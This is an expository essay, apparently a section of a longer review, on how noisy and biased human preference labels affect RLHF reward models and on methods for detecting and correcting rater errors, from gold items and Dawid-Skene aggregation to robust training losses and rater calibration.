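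Preference labels also fit the conditions poorly. The value of c is tiny for lopsided pairs, where small errors matter most. Mistaking a 99% preference for a 97% one changes the lead by 1.12 points, while mistaking 52% for 50% changes it by 0.08. Strictly speaking, real raters must satisfy log-concavity too. A fixed share of shortcuts violates it because B still gets 30% of the labels however large A's lead becomes, though the bound happens to hold in this example.

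### Watching and intervening

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can learn about a biased person over time. A simulated user repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates and learns from the results. The observer sees the choices but not the results.

Some users have a *static* bias, which distorts results in the same way every time. Suppose a user mistakes half of all failures for successes. An option that works 20% of the time then seems to work 60% of the time, and one that works 60% of the time seems to work 80% of the time. An unbiased user whose options actually work 60% and 80% of the time would make the same choices with the same probabilities, provided both users start with the same expectations. Biechy and colleagues prove that no analysis of the choices can tell the two users apart, however long the observer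 watches. In their simulations, several classifiers scored 50%, the same as guessing. An observer who also saw the real results could tell the users apart.

Confirmation bias depends on what the user already believes. The more confident a user with this bias is in an option, the more of its failures they ignore. Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can expose the bias by making the favoured option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a user with strong confirmation bias keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures were enough to separate the two types almost completely. A version that let users choose freely took 27 rounds.

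Forced failures can be useless against a static bias. They reveal nothing if the user overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether watching alone could ever reveal confirmation bias and which interventions would expose the remaining static biases. They tested no human users, and they say practical systems should never fabricate outcomes.

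A rater comparing two finished texts isn't learning from successes and failures, so the model fits regular users of a chatbot better than hired raters. Still, an experimenter can change what raters see and check whether their labels change. This can reveal only biases that respond to something the experimenter can vary. Each design below varies something different.

### Repeated items

Showing raters the same pair again detects only error that changes from one occasion to the next. Suppose each rater has a settled judgement of the pair with the 56% split. If everyone answers carefully, nobody changes their answer. If half of all answers are coin flips, 37.5% of raters change theirs. But if the same 30% of raters always choose the longer response and the rest answer carefully, nobody changes their answer, so repeating the pair does not reveal the bias.

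Saravanan and colleagues show how to use repeat labels, where the same rater judges a pair twice, when raters' judgements may not be settled. Two different raters will disagree about this pair 49% of the time (2 × 0.56 × 0.44). If raters also disagree with themselves 49% of the time, there are no lasting differences between them. If they disagree with themselves only 37.5% of the time, the gap of about 12 points reflects lasting differences, which could be in taste or in habits.

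Measuring this for a single pair takes a lot of data. Under the settings of their simulations, their theorem guarantees the right diagnosis 95% of the time only with about 9,000 repeats of each pair. The simulations worked with at most 64 repeats, but that is still far more than the three to five labels that Nvidia collected. A developer would have to pool many pairs and assume that raters are about equally unstable on all of them.

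Repeated labels also can't show how many raters have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues show that an option to abstain would show this, but they assume people use it honestly. The household surveys on "no opinion" options suggest some people choose them to save effort.

### Randomised order

Showing response A on the left to half the raters and on the right to the others isolates the effect of position. Suppose raters choose A 66% of the time when it is on the left and 46% when it is on the right, for an average of 56%. If the only shortcut is to choose the left-hand response, 20% of raters take it (0.66 − 0.46), and the remaining, careful raters choose A 57.5% of the time (0.46 / 0.80).

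That calculation recovers the careful rate from labels alone, but it needs one experimental change and one assumption. The assumption matters because raters who always choose the left cancel out raters who always choose the right, so the difference shows only which group is larger. Randomising the order also does not detect the habit of choosing by length.

### Gold items

Gold items can expose a rater's habit of choosing the longer response if the shorter response is correct in half of them. The table is based on the assumptions that a careful rater always gets gold items right and that raters take shortcuts as often on gold items as on ordinary ones.

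| What lies behind the 56% | Raters who change their answer on a repeat | Gold items passed when the right answer is shorter | Gold items passed when the right answer is longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of raters always choose the longer response | 0% | 70% | 100% |
| Half of all answers are coin flips | 37.5% | 75% | 75% |
| Everyone answers carefully | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The gold items distinguish all three accounts. A developer who finds pass rates of 70% and 100% can divide the observed 56% by 0.7 to recover the careful rate of 80%. If the right answer were always the longer response, raters with the length habit would pass every test.

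Gold items, which are test items with known answers, are a doubtful guide to how raters label other items. They tend to be easy, and people probably take fewer shortcuts on easy items, so gold items will understate how often raters take shortcuts on hard ones. Raters who recognise a test item will also take more care over it. Gold items miss errors on questions of taste, which have no answer key.

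### Several raters and the Dawid-Skene model

Developers who have no answer key usually compare raters with one another instead. Dawid and Skene devised a way to do this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) for patients' medical records, where several observers may record the same fact differently and nobody knows who is right.

Their model assumes that each item has one true answer and that each rater has personal error rates. For a choice between A and B, let π be the share of pairs on which A is truly better. Then

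P(labels) = π × product of P(each rater's label, if A is better) + (1 − π) × product of P(each rater's label, if B is better)

Multiplying the raters' probabilities in this way requires *conditional independence*: once we know the true answer, one rater's mistake tells us nothing about another's.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes how to fit the model by alternating between two steps. The algorithm first uses the current error rates to estimate the probability that each possible answer is the true one. It then compares each rater's labels with those estimates to update the error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 70% of the time, and A and B are equally likely to be better before any labels are seen. If the first rater picks A and the others pick B, the odds are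 9 × (3/7)², or about 1.65 to 1, in favour of A, even though most raters picked B.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) explains that three raters are enough under these assumptions. Three raters can produce eight patterns of labels, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. The model also has seven unknowns: π and two error rates per rater. Two raters give only three independent numbers for five unknowns. Even three raters are enough only if we assume that raters are right more often than wrong. Without that assumption, a mirror-image solution, in which every true answer is reversed and every rater is usually mistaken, fits equally well.

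So the model isolates each rater's errors without any gold items. But it assumes one "true answer" for everybody rather than a considered judgement for each rater. If two careful raters want different things, the model has to treat at least one of them as mistaken. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied it to two sets of human safety ratings, and genuine differences of opinion almost disappeared. The model gave one answer a probability above 99% on 92% of items in one set and 98% in the other.

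### How a shared bias passes for truth

Suppose five raters each choose the longer response 90% of the time, while careful reading would favour it on 60% of pairs. If the raters' choices are independent once we know which response is longer, the Dawid-Skene model fits the labels perfectly by treating the longer response as the true answer.

The model then estimates that every rater is 90% accurate. Their real accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%. When all five choose the longer response, the model calculates odds of about 59,000 to 1 that it is better, but the actual chance is still 60%. Adding more raters with the same habit would raise the calculated odds without making that response any more likely to be better.

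If a sixth rater reads everything, is always correct, and chooses the longer response on 60% of pairs, the model estimates their accuracy at 60% and gives their label less than a fifth of the weight of any other rater's. A developer who removed the rater with the lowest estimated accuracy would then be removing the only good one.

Real biases are usually weaker than this, and checks of the model's fit may miss them. Medical statisticians use the same model to assess diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which tended to make the same mistakes on diseased patients. Standard checks detected a problem in 65–74% of cases, but they identified the correlated pair only 10–12% of the time and wrongly flagged the other two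 tests 50–65% of the time. The model typically overestimated how well the correlated tests detected disease, by about nine percentage points.

Modelling the shared errors explicitly brings back the original difficulty. In *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) note that adding a term for dependence can leave too little information for a unique estimate. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of methods for diagnosing schistosomiasis, reports that with ten or fewer tests it is usually very hard to tell two common forms of dependence apart, even though they imply substantially different accuracies. In preference datasets, raters play the role of tests, and there are rarely ten per pair.

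It is sometimes fair to assume that errors are independent. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* found no convincing evidence of correlated errors between laboratory tests for a genetic variant. But those laboratories used different methods, whereas raters on one project read the same guidelines, use the same interface and often work in a hurry, so their errors may be correlated.

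AI judges are likely to have the same trouble because they share training data and prompts. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that a method that assumes the judges are independent can keep getting a fixed share of labels wrong however many judges vote, even if each judge does better than chance. The judges sometimes all err together, and the method then treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence.

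It helps to anchor the model to items with known answers. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark of labelled video clips, fixed the answers to its gold items and used each rater's record on them as the starting point for estimating that rater's error rates. In the length example, balanced gold items would show that the five raters were not 90% accurate. But the gold answers have to come from a source more reliable than the raters. Each gold answer in *VGGSounder* came from five independent annotations, and a bias shared by the annotators would have carried over into the gold answers.

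### Expert re-reading

A developer can also pay for careful second readings of a random sample of pairs. This isolates the errors that come from haste, including those that all the hurried raters share. For example, raters might choose the shorter of two responses 56% of the time on first reading, but 80% of the time in 100 careful readings of similar pairs. The margin of error on the 80% figure is about eight points, which is small enough to rule out a careful rate of 56% or 62%.

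What the developer learns depends on who does the re-reading. If the original raters read again with more time, the result estimates their considered judgement. If an expert does it, the result also reflects knowledge the raters lack, so a difference from the original labels may come from the raters' ignorance rather than their haste.

The pairs sent to the expert for re-reading must be a random sample. If only disputed pairs were sent, the expert would never see the worst errors, because raters who share a strong bias tend to agree. Even with a random sample, re-reading misses any bias that survives careful reading, such as a preference for confident prose that the expert shares with the raters.

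### Response times

When people choose inconsistently, we can't infer their preferences from those choices without assuming something about how their errors are distributed. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) prove that response times, which every rating interface could record, can remove the need for that assumption. The response times must meet a certain condition, which standard models of choice in economics and psychology satisfy.

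If everyone prefers A to B and C to D, their choices don't show which preference is stronger. Response times might, if people decide faster when they have a strong preference. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) found, in simulations based on three real datasets, that adding response times to choices made it easier to identify the option people liked best.

Response times thus help show how strongly people prefer one response, which a single choice doesn't show, but they can't reliably separate a strong preference from a lack of effort. Suppose 30% of the labels on our code example arrive within ten seconds and all favour B, while 80% of the slower ones favour A. The fast labels could come from people who habitually choose by length, or from people who immediately liked B's tidier code.

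Results on real preference labels are discouraging so far. The method in *ResponseRank* compares response times only within groups of similar labels, such as those from one rater, because some people are slower than others. With simulated response times, it matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training while using 61–83% of the data. On MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 crowdworkers, response times helped little. The workers also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, which may have obscured the time they took to decide.

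Agreement between raters was a better guide to preference strength than response time. When *ResponseRank* used agreement instead, the reward model scored three percentage points higher on a separate benchmark than one trained the ordinary way. But agreement has the same weakness here as in the Dawid-Skene model. If raters share a preference for longer responses, they will agree most where the lengths differ most, and the method will record those as their strongest preferences.

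## Methods that bring the reward model closer to the judgement

A developer may suspect that some labels are wrong without knowing which ones. To measure how much harm such labels do if left uncorrected, Wu swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the training pairs in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with 160,800 comparisons for training and 8,552 for testing. Wu then trained reward models on the altered data and tested them on unaltered pairs.

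### What uncorrected errors do

The swaps shrank the *reward margin*, the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. The margin halved once Wu had swapped about 16% of the labels for a small model with 86 million parameters, and 33% for one with 2 billion. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response scores higher, changed much less. For the small model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy could easily miss the problem.

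A smaller margin does little harm by itself. If every score difference halves, the developer can halve the penalty weight τ and get the same policy. Changes in the order of the responses matter more, and accuracy partly hides them. With 10% of labels swapped, the order changed in 11% of test pairs, but nearly as many pairs moved towards the recorded label as away from it. (Some of these changes would probably have happened in any retraining.)

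The correlation between a response's score and its length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. With 50% swapped, where the labels carry no information, it fell back to 0.15, but the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores and lengths, was 0.39. Random swaps don't favour longer responses, so the tendency to score them higher probably comes from the model or its training rather than from the labels.

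Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. Picking with that same model improved the score by 0.335 over a random choice. Picking with a model trained with half the labels swapped gave an improvement of about zero. Wu warns that the scores this model gave its own picks still rose as the number of candidates grew. That would happen with any scoring rule, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the first one.

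Errors in close pairs seemed to do the most damage. When Wu swapped the 30% of labels with the smallest margins, the order changed in 40% of test pairs, almost as many as after swapping half of all labels at random (44%). Swapping the 30% with the largest margins changed the order in only 23%. This is worrying because raters probably make more mistakes when two responses are close.

The result is also surprising, because swapping all the labels on a pair where 52% of raters prefer A lowers that share only to 48%, while swapping them where 95% prefer A lowers it to 5%. Wu suggests that reward models learn disproportionately from close pairs. But that can't be the whole explanation, because under the Bradley-Terry loss, a reversed label on a clear pair produces a larger gradient on the scores than any label on a close pair.

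All these figures have two limits. The swaps were added to HH-RLHF, where Wu estimates that 10–15% of labels were already wrong. The experiment also treats the original labels as correct, so it measures how far the reward model drifts from what raters recorded.

### Correcting for a known error rate

Suppose raters record the opposite of their judgement with probability ε, whichever response they prefer. If a share q of them judge A to be better, then

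recorded rate for A = (1 − ε) × q + ε × (1 − q)

and rearranging gives

q = (recorded rate − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

In the earlier example of the user's code, 80% of careful answers favoured A, and 30% of all answers were coin flips. Half of the coin flips differ from the careful judgement, so ε is 0.15. The recorded rate was 0.71, and the formula gives (0.71 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 0.80.

To use this in training, a developer needs a corrected loss that averages out to the ordinary loss on the rater's judgement. Write ℓ(A) and ℓ(B) for the ordinary losses when the label favours A or B, and u and v for the corrected ones. A rater who judges A better records A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε, so u and v must satisfy

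(1 − ε) × u + ε × v = ℓ(A)

For a rater who judges B better, they must satisfy

ε × u + (1 − ε) × v = ℓ(B)

Solving the two equations gives

u = [(1 − ε) × ℓ(A) − ε × ℓ(B)] / (1 − 2ε)

and v is the same with A and B exchanged. When A leads by one point, the ordinary losses are 0.31 and 1.31, and with ε = 0.15 the corrected ones are 0.10 and 1.53. If the rater really prefers A, the average corrected loss is 0.85 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 1.53, which is 0.31 again.

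The correction has a price. Each label now pulls harder on the scores, so chance variation matters more, and the developer needs about 2.6 times as many labels to estimate this pair's split as precisely as with error-free answers. The corrected loss also has no lower limit. With one label per pair, a flexible reward model can keep reducing it by pushing the two scores further apart. Putting ε into the response model avoids that problem:

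P(recorded label favours A) = ε + (1 − 2ε) × σ(r(A) − r(B))

Christiano and colleagues' allowance for people who answer at random 10% of the time is this formula with ε = 0.05.

Neither version helps much when the errors follow a cue such as length. If 30% of answers are shortcuts that all favour the longer response, B, the recorded rate for A is 0.56, and the correction with ε = 0.15 raises it only to 0.59 instead of 0.80. If half of all answers are such shortcuts, the recorded rate for A is 0.40 and the correction lowers it to 0.36, further from the true rate. A symmetric correction moves the split away from 50%, so it cannot reverse a majority.

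A developer who knows the direction of the errors can do better. Let e_A be the chance that a judgement for A ends up as a label for B, and e_B the chance of the opposite error. Then

q = (recorded rate − e_B) / (1 − e_A − e_B)

With e_A = 0.30 and e_B = 0, the correction turns 0.56 back into 0.80, but the two rates have to be estimated from gold items or careful re-reading. Using the wrong error rates can introduce new errors. If everyone had answered carefully and 71% really preferred A, correcting with ε = 0.15 would inflate A's lead in log-odds from 0.90 to 1.39.

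### Giving each label its own error term

A single error rate treats a clear pair and a confusing one alike. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, instead gave every label its own correction, δ. Their method, R³M, needs only the ordinary labels and uses the response model

P(recorded label) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + δ)

A positive δ accounts for a label without requiring the chosen response to score higher. If this were free, the method could explain away every label, so training adds a charge of λ × δ to the loss. The best value of δ is then

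δ = log(1/λ − 1) − [r(chosen) − r(rejected)]

or zero if that comes out negative. With λ = 0.6, δ stays at zero unless the chosen response trails by more than 0.4 points. For a misclick that goes against a six-point lead, δ is 5.6.

The method effectively caps each label's influence. Whenever δ is positive, the label pulls on the scores with a strength of exactly λ. The misclick therefore pulls with a strength of 0.6 instead of almost 1, which is still far more than under Christiano and colleagues' formula.

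Bukharin and colleagues prove that a reward learned from partly corrupted labels can be about as accurate as one learned from clean labels, provided the share of corrupted labels shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. A project in which 30% of answers always come from shortcuts doesn't meet that condition.

The first tests of the method used three simulated robots and simulated raters who made three kinds of error. Some were more erratic on close pairs, some gave too much weight to the end of a clip, and some got the clearest pairs wrong. The method beat ordinary training in every setting but one, though the results often overlapped. When the raters judged mainly by the end of the clip, a robot called HalfCheetah reached 79% of the performance it achieved with the true reward, compared with 69% under ordinary training. So the method can reduce the harm from some systematic errors, even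 though its theory covers only rare errors.

The results for errors on clear pairs contradict Wu, who reversed the labels on the clearest 30% of pairs and found the signal largely intact. With about 6% of labels reversed, all on the clearest pairs, ordinary training still brought HalfCheetah to 94% of its performance with the true reward. With 25% reversed, ordinary training reached only 9% and the corrected method 21%. Robot clips with a known reward differ greatly from chatbot conversations, but until somebody explains the discrepancy, it would be unwise to assume that errors on clear pairs are harmless.

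Bukharin and colleagues also applied the method to unaltered human labels, using a version for direct preference optimization. They had Claude 3 Sonnet compare the trained model's responses to 800 prompts with those of the starting model. The model trained with the correction won 64% of comparisons for dialogue and 62% for summaries, against 60% and 58% for the model trained without it. The method gave a positive δ to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels, and Claude agreed with those labels less often than with the rest. The shares of labels with a positive δ don't estimate the raters' error rate, because the developer can raise or lower them by changing λ. When the researchers also reversed a random share of the labels for both tasks, the model trained with the correction again did better than the one trained without it.

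### Leaving out labels that don't fit

Another approach is to compare each label with the labels on similar responses. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, do this with a technique for matching two sets of items as cheaply as possible. Their method, SelectiveRM, works with ratings of single responses instead of comparisons. It has four steps:

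1. Convert each prompt and response into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers.
2. Calculate the cost of matching each recorded label to each of the reward model's predictions. The cost is high when the texts differ or when the label and the prediction disagree.
3. Find the cheapest matching that uses only a set share of the labels, and leave out the rest.
4. Train on the matched labels, then repeat.

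If nine of ten nearly identical responses are labelled "good" and one is labelled "bad", the "bad" label disagrees with the predictions for all its neighbours, so it is hard to fit and the method drops it. The method assumes that raters' correct labels agree with those on similar texts and their wrong ones don't.

Pan and colleagues tested this on three public datasets. They turned each rating into a yes-or-no label, flipped 20% of the training labels at random, and left the test labels unchanged. The table gives the average squared error on the test labels.

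| Dataset | No correction | Flip-rate correction | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness, rated by people) | 0.083 | 0.080 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback (overall quality, rated by GPT-4) | 0.120 | 0.117 | 0.107 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm, rated by people and AI) | 0.089 | 0.083 | 0.057 |

The flips here were random, as a flip-rate correction assumes, but the correction helped little, perhaps because it had to estimate the flip rate from the labels. SelectiveRM did better on all three datasets. Policies trained with its reward model also gave safer responses to hostile prompts, according to another AI judge, though most of the gains were small. On one test, the share of safe responses rose from 72.7% to 74.5%.

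The method uses software to estimate how many labels are wrong, and leaves out labels based on that estimate. The estimates were 3.6% for HelpSteer but 39% for HH-RLHF. The second figure probably doesn't mean that raters got 39% of their comparisons wrong. HH-RLHF has exactly twice as many labels as training pairs, which suggests that Pan and colleagues labelled each response separately as chosen or rejected. A poor response can be the better of two, but its "chosen" label looks wrong when the response is considered alone.

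Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when errors imitate a consistent pattern, and give deliberate sabotage as the worrying case. Raters who share a taste for longer responses can also make consistent errors without intending to. As in the Dawid-Skene model, this can make a careful rater who resists that taste look unreliable.

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) address shared biases by checking the training labels against a small, separate validation set whose labels reflect the intended judgement. An *influence function* estimates how much each training label raises or lowers the reward model's error on that set, and the developer inspects the labels that raise it most. To look for length bias, Min and colleagues used 2,629 pairs in which the better response was also concise.

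Researchers tested the method by reversing 6.6% of 15,000 HH-RLHF labels to favour longer responses and, in a separate test, 4.2% to favour flattering ones. The method was better at finding the reversed labels than GPT-4o or standard outlier detection methods. They also ran it on the original labels, and people who checked 100 of the labels it flagged considered 47 wrong.

That is one of the few checks of a correction method against human re-judgement, but the 47% figure is weak evidence that the method works. Participants in Wu's choice-blindness experiment disagreed with about 44% of the HH-RLHF labels they saw, which nobody had flagged as suspicious. The two figures may not be comparable, since people can disagree with a label without calling it wrong. Still, a good test would have people check flagged and randomly chosen labels without knowing which are which. The results also depend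 heavily on the validation set. If every better response in it is concise, the method may flag raters who correctly preferred a longer one.

### Adjusting for how each rater uses the scale

Some raters give high scores to everything, and some spread their scores more widely than others. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this when raters score single responses and the dataset records who gave each score. The method leaves the reward model as it is and fits a line for each rater:

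rater's score = slope × reward model's score + offset + random error

Many raters give only a few scores, so their own lines are unreliable. Raj therefore moves each rater's slope and offset towards the average, by an amount that depends on

weight on the rater's own estimate = variance between raters / (variance between raters + sampling variance of the estimate)

Suppose raters' offsets have a variance of 100, and one rater's offset is estimated at 20 points above average. If that estimate has a sampling variance of 100, the weight is 0.5 and PEBS sets the offset at 10 points above average. With four times as many scores, the sampling variance falls to 25, the weight rises to 0.8 and the offset becomes 16. The many-facet Rasch model also estimates each rater's severity, but PEBS works with the output of any finished reward model.

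Raj tested PEBS by predicting held-out scores from 1,394 raters in the PRISM dataset. The typical error on the 100-point scale was 25.5 points with one line for all raters, 23.7 with a separate line for each rater, and 23.3 with PEBS, an 8.6% improvement over the single line. On the PluriHarms harm ratings, the improvement was 9.7%.

Most of the gain came from the offsets. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error on PRISM by about 7.5%, and Raj found that this part of the gain appears even with a reward model whose scores have been scrambled. It comes from learning that some raters give higher scores than others, which doesn't help identify the better response. As long as a rater's slope is positive, the line can't change which of two responses the rater is predicted to prefer, and accuracy on pairs was 68.3% with or without PEBS. Offsets also cancel when raters compare two responses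 directly, so PEBS is less useful for ordinary preference labels.

The adjustment made predictions worse for 28% of raters. When a rater had given about three scores, it did worse than using a single line for everyone, and it began to help at five. Raj also warns that it pulls raters with few scores hardest towards the average, so if those raters come mostly from minorities, it will weaken their unusual views most.

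The test shows that PEBS predicts recorded scores better, but not that it gets closer to the judgement. A low harm score might mean that the rater uses the slider differently or that the rater considers the prompt less harmful. The fitted line is the same in both cases, but a developer should remove the offset only in the first.

### Letting an AI judge decide which labels to trust

Raters sometimes make the same reasoning mistake, and comparing their answers won't expose it. In a famous example, people read about Linda, a bright philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

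Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use an AI judge to look for such mistakes. For each label, the judge estimates the probability D that the chosen response reflects a cognitive bias. The method then sets β, the rater's assumed consistency, separately for that label. In the larger of two experiments, the formula was

β = σ(30 × (0.40 − D))

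The label counts almost fully when D = 0.3 (β = 0.95) and hardly at all when D = 0.5 (β = 0.05).

Unlike a separate β for each rater, this method can correct a bias that raters share, because β depends on which response the rater chose. Suppose three raters choose the biased answer to a question and one chooses the correct answer, and the AI judge assigns D = 0.5 to the biased choices and D = 0.3 to the correct one. Ordinary training would put the correct answer 1.1 points behind. The adjusted β puts it about 2.6 points ahead, so the judge's values of D reverse the majority's preference.

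An ablation on a small set of questions confirms that the effect comes from making β depend on the chosen response. The model trained this way answered 54.6% of test questions correctly, compared with 9.4% when β depended only on whether the question was likely to provoke a bias and 9.9% with no adjustment.

The main test used about 29,000 multiple-choice cases covering 29 biases. Horter and colleagues simulated the raters, giving each training question three labels for the biased answer and one for the correct answer. They then trained a reward model and a policy on these labels. The policy chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time with the adjustment to β and 1.8% of the time with β fixed at 1. Before this training, the same language model chose it 42.4% of the time. With equal numbers of biased and correct labels, the policy chose the correct answer 82.7% of the time with the adjustment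 and 47.9% without it.

The result depends heavily on the AI judge's accuracy. The adjustment raised the policy's accuracy by over 80 points for the 21 biases on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point for the four on which it was close to guessing. Horter and colleagues also tuned the formula on questions with known answers, and used 20 examples of each bias to find cases where the judge was systematically wrong and reverse its verdicts. A developer would need similar examples for every bias that might affect chatbot ratings.

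Length bias would be hard to correct with an AI judge. The AI judges in *PRIMEAPE* favoured longer responses more than people did, so a similar judge might give less weight to the very labels that go against the bias. Many chatbot responses also have no correct answer to check the judge against. Horter and colleagues recognise that letting an AI overrule people's choices risks paternalism, but argue that decades of psychology justify it for well-established biases.

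### What the tests compared the scores with

Each of these methods improved on ordinary training in its own tests, but the tests used different standards of success.

| Method | Errors in the labels | What counted as right |
|---|---|---|
| R³M | Simulated errors for robots; for text, none added in one test and random flips in another | The robots' true reward, and Claude's verdict on text |
| SelectiveRM | 20% of labels flipped at random | The recorded labels before the flips |
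| Influence functions | Labels reversed to favour length or flattery, and none added in a second test | The known reversals, and other people's opinion of 100 labels |
| PEBS | None added | Other scores from the same raters |
| β set by an AI judge | Simulated raters who usually chose a biased answer | The known correct answer |

None of these studies compared the reward model's scores with what the original raters concluded after reading the same pairs carefully. Injected errors are useful because the researchers know which labels they changed. But the researchers also choose the form of the error, and real raters may err in ways that resemble sincere preferences. Recovering the original label after a random flip doesn't show that the label matched anyone's considered judgement.

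For factual matters, questions with known answers come closer to the rater's considered judgement, since a careful rater would often find the right answer. But some people would still get the Linda problem wrong after an hour's thought, so a method that does well on it may be recovering the truth rather than their judgement.

### Training raters to fit the model

Developers can also keep the same response model and change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, researchers taught people a game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then showed people two short stretches of driving and asked which they preferred.

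People could answer by at least two rules. They could add up the points in each stretch, as most RLHF methods for such tasks assume, or they could consider *regret*, meaning how far each stretch fell short of the best possible driving. A stretch in which the vehicle picks up a coin while heading away from its destination may earn more points than another but also have more regret. An algorithm that assumes one rule will misinterpret answers from people who follow the other.

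The most direct intervention was to display each stretch's points or regret on the screen. The researchers didn't tell people to use the number, but in a test with 124 participants, choices moved significantly towards the rule that matched the number shown. Reward models trained on these choices also led to near-optimal driving more often, although displaying the points made no difference with the largest training sets. This is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could already calculate the right numbers wouldn't need human feedback.

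Training raters is more practical. The researchers taught people to calculate either points or regret, let them practise with feedback, and then had them compare 50 pairs without seeing the numbers. With ten people in each group, both kinds of training brought choices significantly closer to the intended rule. But only training in regret produced better reward models, while those learned from people trained in points performed comparatively poorly. Making raters' choices fit the assumed response model better therefore doesn't guarantee a better reward model.

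The effect also didn't always carry over to a new task. Some people trained on the driving game and then judged a spaceship game with different rewards. Those who had learned to add up points still did so, but those who had learned to judge by regret showed no significant shift. The researchers suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to calculate and that group reported more trouble concentrating. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect for only some combinations of rule and game.

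These results have limited direct use for chatbots, because the two rules differ only when people judge a sequence of decisions, and most chatbot training compares single responses. The results may matter more for AI agents that carry out long tasks.

The researchers say they want to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. This distinction is reasonable in the game, because everyone had learned the same point values and the training didn't alter them. Raters of chatbot responses aren't given point values. A rater choosing between a warm reply to a grieving user and a more informative one has to decide how much warmth is worth, and training can influence that decision.

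In the four-step account of survey answers, teaching raters what "slightly better" means changes only how they map a judgement onto the options, whereas teaching them to count correct facts changes how they form the judgement. In an extreme case, a developer could train all raters to choose the response with more words. The labels would then be highly consistent and fit the Bradley-Terry model very well, but they would no longer reflect the raters' own view of which response was better.

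## Arguments over which of the two a reward model should fit

Raters who merely counted words would give labels that a reward model could predict almost perfectly. If that still counts as a failure, the labels must be there to express something beyond themselves. The argument for fitting the latent judgement rests on four premises:

1. Recorded labels deviate systematically from raters' judgements.
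2. There is a determinate judgement for them to deviate from.
3. Developers can estimate that judgement better than by taking the labels at face value.
4. That judgement is what a reward model should learn.

Someone who would rather fit the recorded labels needs to reject only one of these.

### Do labels deviate enough to matter?

An experiment by Kern and colleagues provides good evidence that recorded labels deviate somewhat from workers' judgements. The screen layout alone changed how many tweets workers marked as offensive. Their judgements of the tweets presumably didn't differ on average between layouts, so the labels from at least one layout must have misrepresented those judgements.

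Someone who favours fitting the recorded labels can accept this and reply that such errors rarely matter in practice. Ghafouri and colleagues discuss this objection to their own position and agree that many comparisons involve a clear difference in quality. They also acknowledge that nobody yet knows how common the problem is in real datasets or how much it harms finished models.

The reply works best for clear pairs, where a small bias can't change the order, and is weaker for close pairs because optimisation amplifies small biases.

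### Is there a judgement to recover?

Economists have had a similar argument about consumers. Experiments show that people's choices depend on details that seem irrelevant. Many behavioural economists treat the inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object that this approach treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychology.

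In one of their examples, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who already had the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, so the difference looks irrational. But we can't tell from the difference whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

In another example, Joe takes cake or fruit at a cafeteria depending on which is more prominent. If he gained unlimited attention, knowledge, reasoning power and self-control but was otherwise unchanged, he would know exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. Unless there is a correct formula for weighing health against enjoyment, he might still conclude that neither is better overall and take whichever is more prominent. He would not be making a mistake, so there would be no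 hidden preference to recover.

A rater who has to choose between a warm reply and a thorough one may be in Joe's position. Mistakes are easier to identify when the options can be ranked independently of anyone's opinion. Infante and colleagues accept that people make a mistake when they pay more than they need to for identical energy, because the tariffs can be ranked by price. Similarly, a rater can be mistaken about whether a piece of code runs.

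Defenders of the economists' approach reply that they don't need to assume an inner rational agent. If someone cares about their health and regrets every sugar binge, those attitudes are evidence that the binges are mistakes. Ghafouri and colleagues list comparable signs of a genuine preference: it lasts over time, stays the same when the question is reworded, predicts what the person does and fits with related attitudes. A developer could check at least the first two before correcting anything.

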